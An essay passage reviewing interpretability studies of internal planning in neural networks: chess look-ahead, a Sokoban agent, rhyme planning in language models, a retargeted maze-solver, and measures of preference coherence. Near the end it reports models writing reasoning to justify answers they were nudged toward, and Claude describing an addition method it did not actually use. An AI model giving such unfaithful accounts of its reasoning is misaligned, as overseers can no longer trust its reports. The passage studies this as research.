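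Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line, so they didn't test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that the network considers several lines. He found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

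A network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out for each layer which move the same network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different, usually quieter, move. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles.

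The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Patching gave a similar pattern to before, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead's result. When they shifted the activations to make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

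If a developer re-aimed this network's look-ahead, as Wentworth proposed doing with an AI's search, the network's preference for safety might therefore still determine its move.

### Two-way search in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planning program or model of how the game works.

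Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The readings usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before acting, the readings predicted its later actions better, as would be expected if it was using the time to improve its plan.

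To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one of the boxes. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

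| Intervention | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Make the agent push the box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in a similar network. Some sets of activations form a map of the board, on which a high value means roughly "push a box right from here". Learned connections extend these values one square at a time, from boxes and from targets. At an obstacle the values become negative, and the same connections carry the negative values back along the route, erasing it. When a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the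 other.

The network depends heavily on these maps. Erasing the 59 sets of activations that hold routes reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 sets. The researchers also understood the procedure well enough to extend it to a larger board. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but after they made the connections that lengthen routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a level on a forty-by-forty board.

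Taufeeque and colleagues consider this network an existence proof of an agent that has learned to optimize internally. It searches even in Oliver Sourbut's narrow sense, because it generates partial routes and discards bad ones. This is evidence against the view that reward-based training can only produce a collection of unconnected reflexes.

But some of the agent's preferences aren't stored separately in the network. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, and the agent prefers short routes, but the maps don't record a route's length. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. Someone hoping to change this preference would find no stored instruction to rewrite.

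This is also far from general-purpose search. The connections that lengthen a route represent a move to a neighbouring square, so they would not help in planning a chess attack or a funeral. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent that played a simplified Pac-Man, but that agent was a separate network trained on that game. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

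### Planning a rhyme

A language model is a better place to look for a shared planner, because the same network handles many kinds of task. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word at a time, ever plans ahead. Researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), activations for "rabbit" were present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to it as well as the ending.

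The researchers also inserted activations for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. But they found activations for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed planned words in the others, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required a plan to cause both the later word and the preceding words that prepare for it. In one easy test, the models completed "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". All five models could produce "a" when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the largest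 model's activations for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an".

The models planned much less when they wrote couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the activations for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. But the words in between suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so the models were mostly choosing a sound in advance without choosing words that led up to it.

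Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They too could change the rhyme by altering activations at a single position near the end of the first line, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. They then gave each model second lines it had written, with the first line and the final word removed, and had it supply the missing word. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

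These results are easier to reconcile if the models plan only a few words ahead. A line that breaks off at "in the" is likely to end in "night", which would be enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test. Hanna and Ameisen found activations that prepared for "night" just before one model wrote "in the night", but they found such cases in only a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that no single process does all this planning in the models they studied. The models use different mechanisms to choose between "a" and "an" and to complete a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' abilities as "piecemeal", and suggest that a model first learns to plan where the situation is common and planning reduces its training error the most. Shard theorists would expect something like this. Under Wentworth's compression argument, a shared planner should eventually replace the separate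 ones, but models of this size may be too small to test that. Larger models were better at both kinds of planning.

### Redirecting a maze-solver

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives the example of an AI trained to find cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, a team supervised by Alex Turner, examined such a network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

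The network's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separated and predicted which way the network would go from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for how many steps away it was.

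About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 sets of activations tracked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The researchers then raised just one of the 32,768 activations at that depth, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese.

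They measured this redirection with the average probability that the network gave to each step along the direct path to the chosen square, using a geometric mean so that long and short paths are comparable. Averaged over all the squares in small mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 sets. These figures are per step, not success rates for whole paths. At 0.647 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3 percent of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Redirection also worked less well for squares far from the route to the usual corner.

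Shard theorists can cite this network because it has at least two goals, circumstances affect which one it pursues, and its representation of the cheese is spread over many activations, with a lot of duplication. Believers in retargetable search can point out that changing one number, without any new training, redirected the network to a different location, which it could often still reach.

But the edit changed where the cheese seemed to be, and left the network's attraction to cheese alone. Similarly, a driver who follows a misleading sign to a bakery goes to the wrong place but still wants bread. This distinction doesn't matter for a route-finder like A*, whose goal is a location, but it matters for alignment because developers want to change what an AI pursues without having to deceive it about the world. The later experiments also fell short of changing the goal.

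| Network | What the researchers changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Maze-solver (Mini and colleagues) | Where the cheese seemed to be | The attraction to cheese |
| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | The route | The aim of getting boxes onto targets |
| Language models (Maar and colleagues) | The sound of the rhyme | The task of rhyming |

The rhyming experiment comes closest to what Wentworth's proposal requires, because the models kept most of their skill with the new target. But every target was a sound the models had often rhymed before. A stronger demonstration would show a planner planning just as well for a kind of goal it had never pursued, such as the Sokoban agent trapping boxes in corners.

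### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable, and two groups have tried to measure this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs from a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

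They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the standard deviation of that utility, and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. If x and y have averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the difference in averages is 0.6. Dividing it by √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 gives 0.6, so the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 73 percent of the time. The better the formula fits a model's answers, the closer those answers are to a single ranking.

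Larger models fitted better and also had fewer circular preferences. Two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three outcomes are circular, so a model choosing at random would produce a circular pattern 25 percent of the time. In the largest models the figure was below 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

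This is good evidence that larger models' stated preferences are more orderly, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation. But a coherent optimizer also has to act on its preferences, and the central measure here is what models say when asked to choose. Combining answers from the two orders in which the options are presented can also hide some inconsistency, because a model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between the outcomes rather than inconsistent. However, Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent across different versions of a question.

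Nearly all the questions were choices between two outcomes with no further context, so a consistent ranking in the questionnaire doesn't rule out the possibility that motives change from one situation to another, as Amodei and the shard theorists describe.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the consistency of errors instead. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is

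variance / (bias² + variance)

It is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that the right answer is 10 and that three models each answer three times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 16 | 10.7 | 40% |
| 6, 10, 14 | 0 | 10.7 | 100% |

The first model is reliably wrong, as an AI with the wrong goal might be. The third is right on average but unpredictable. Hägele and colleagues adapted this measure to science questions, programming tasks and AI safety questions, and tested models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

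The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen-3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

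Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 0.5 and variance from 2 to 0.5, both have improved, yet incoherence has risen from 20 to 50 percent. Also, varied wrong answers to a chemistry question may reflect ignorance, since even an agent with one fixed goal would guess differently each time if it didn't know the answer.

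Developers can also remove much of the variance by combining attempts, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, incoherence is 80 percent. Averaging ten independent attempts reduces the variance to 0.4 and the incoherence to about 29 percent, but leaves the bias unchanged. If a large system of AIs checked one another's work, a mistaken goal they all shared could therefore survive after most of their random errors were gone.

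The two sets of findings are compatible, just as a chess player may always prefer winning and still blunder differently every game. Mazeika and colleagues' results are more relevant to whether models have a stable ranking of outcomes, and Hägele and colleagues' to whether models could act on such a ranking reliably through a long task. Both groups tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither measured whether a model keeps the same final goal over weeks of work in different roles.

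### Plans written out in text

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, largely meet Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search. Given goals as different as moving house, repairing a program and proving a theorem, they return plans that often work, as the mathematical results of 2026 showed. Many also seem to meet Sourbut's stricter definition, since they propose an approach in writing, find a flaw in it and try another.

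Sandmann and colleagues mention one interpretation in which the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought, and training reinforces the chains that led to correct answers. Leela's network similarly learns to imitate the results of an outside search. In both cases, repeated search can turn into habit. After enough training, a model may write the successful line of reasoning immediately, without showing any of the alternatives that earlier versions had to try.

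A model can plan in text without having a planner inside the network. Planning in text fits the view of planning as a loop of learned influences, which the defender of shard theory put to Ruthenis, but a compact planner could also be producing each step. Hanna and Ameisen give a reason such planning might become more common. In a model's initial training, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model chose badly, so failing to plan rarely hurts its performance, but a model that learns from the results of its own writing has to continue from its mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

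A user can give such a system a new task by typing a different request, but as with Wentworth's colleague, this doesn't replace whatever makes it follow requests. The written reasoning also may not determine the answer. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote an argument that justified it. In those cases, the conclusion came first and the apparent search was written to reach it. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the readable text, changing a step in the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

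### What models report about their own methods

Anthropic's researchers also compared a model's account of its method with the method itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Its activations showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

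When asked how it had got the answer, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it presumably appeared many times in the model's training text. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, so its explanation could accurately describe how people add but be false about how it had done this sum. Nisbett and Wilson found much the same in people.

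Models can report simpler aspects of a decision more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), including Adam Morris, trained language models to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights, for example caring more about natural light than about quiet. The training examples never stated the weights, but the models could still report them with some accuracy. Further training made their reports more accurate, including on decisions that this training hadn't covered. This resembles Morris's results with people, who reported such weights much better than they named their methods.

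A language model's report that it has a single planner is a description of its own method, like the explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the 1, which didn't match its internal computation. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people write "I decided" and "I wanted". A model without a central planner would probably produce similar descriptions of itself, so its report would be even weaker evidence than a person's. Researchers can at least compare a model's report with its activations, as Anthropic's researchers did with the sum.
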